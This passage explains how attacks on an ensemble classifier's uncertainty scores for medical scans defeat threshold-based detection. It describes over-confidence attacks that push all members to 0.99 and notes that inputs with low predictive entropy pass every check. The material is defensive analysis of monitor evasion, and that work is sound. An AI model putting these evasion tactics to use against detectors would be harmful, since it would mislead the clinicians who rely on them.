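The check wouldn't detect an attack that moves all four members to 0.99, because the scores would look like those for an easy photograph. The stabilizing attack, one of the most effective over-confidence attacks, aims for this result, so recording more scores does little against it. Recording them mainly helps detect the easier attack of making the members agree at 0.65.

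Separate thresholds have a similar limit. Suppose a system rejects an input if predictive entropy is above 0.4, mutual information is above 0.1 or variance is above 0.08. An attacker may have to lower all three scores, but any input with predictive entropy below 0.08 passes, because the other two scores can't exceed predictive entropy. An under-confidence attacker needs to raise only one score. Rejecting an input only when all three scores are high would make under-confidence attacks harder, but the other attacker would then need to lower only one score. When any one check can reject an input, extra checks also add false alarms, since three checks that each flag 1% of clean inputs can together flag up to 3%.

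Joint monitoring, like any other detection method, has to be tested against an attacker who knows every check and tries to pass them all. The defender also needs to decide what happens after an alarm. If the system only sends a flagged scan to a doctor, an attacker who wanted to make the model under-confident has succeeded even though the check worked. Fetching the scan again from the machine that made it would help if the scan was altered in transit.
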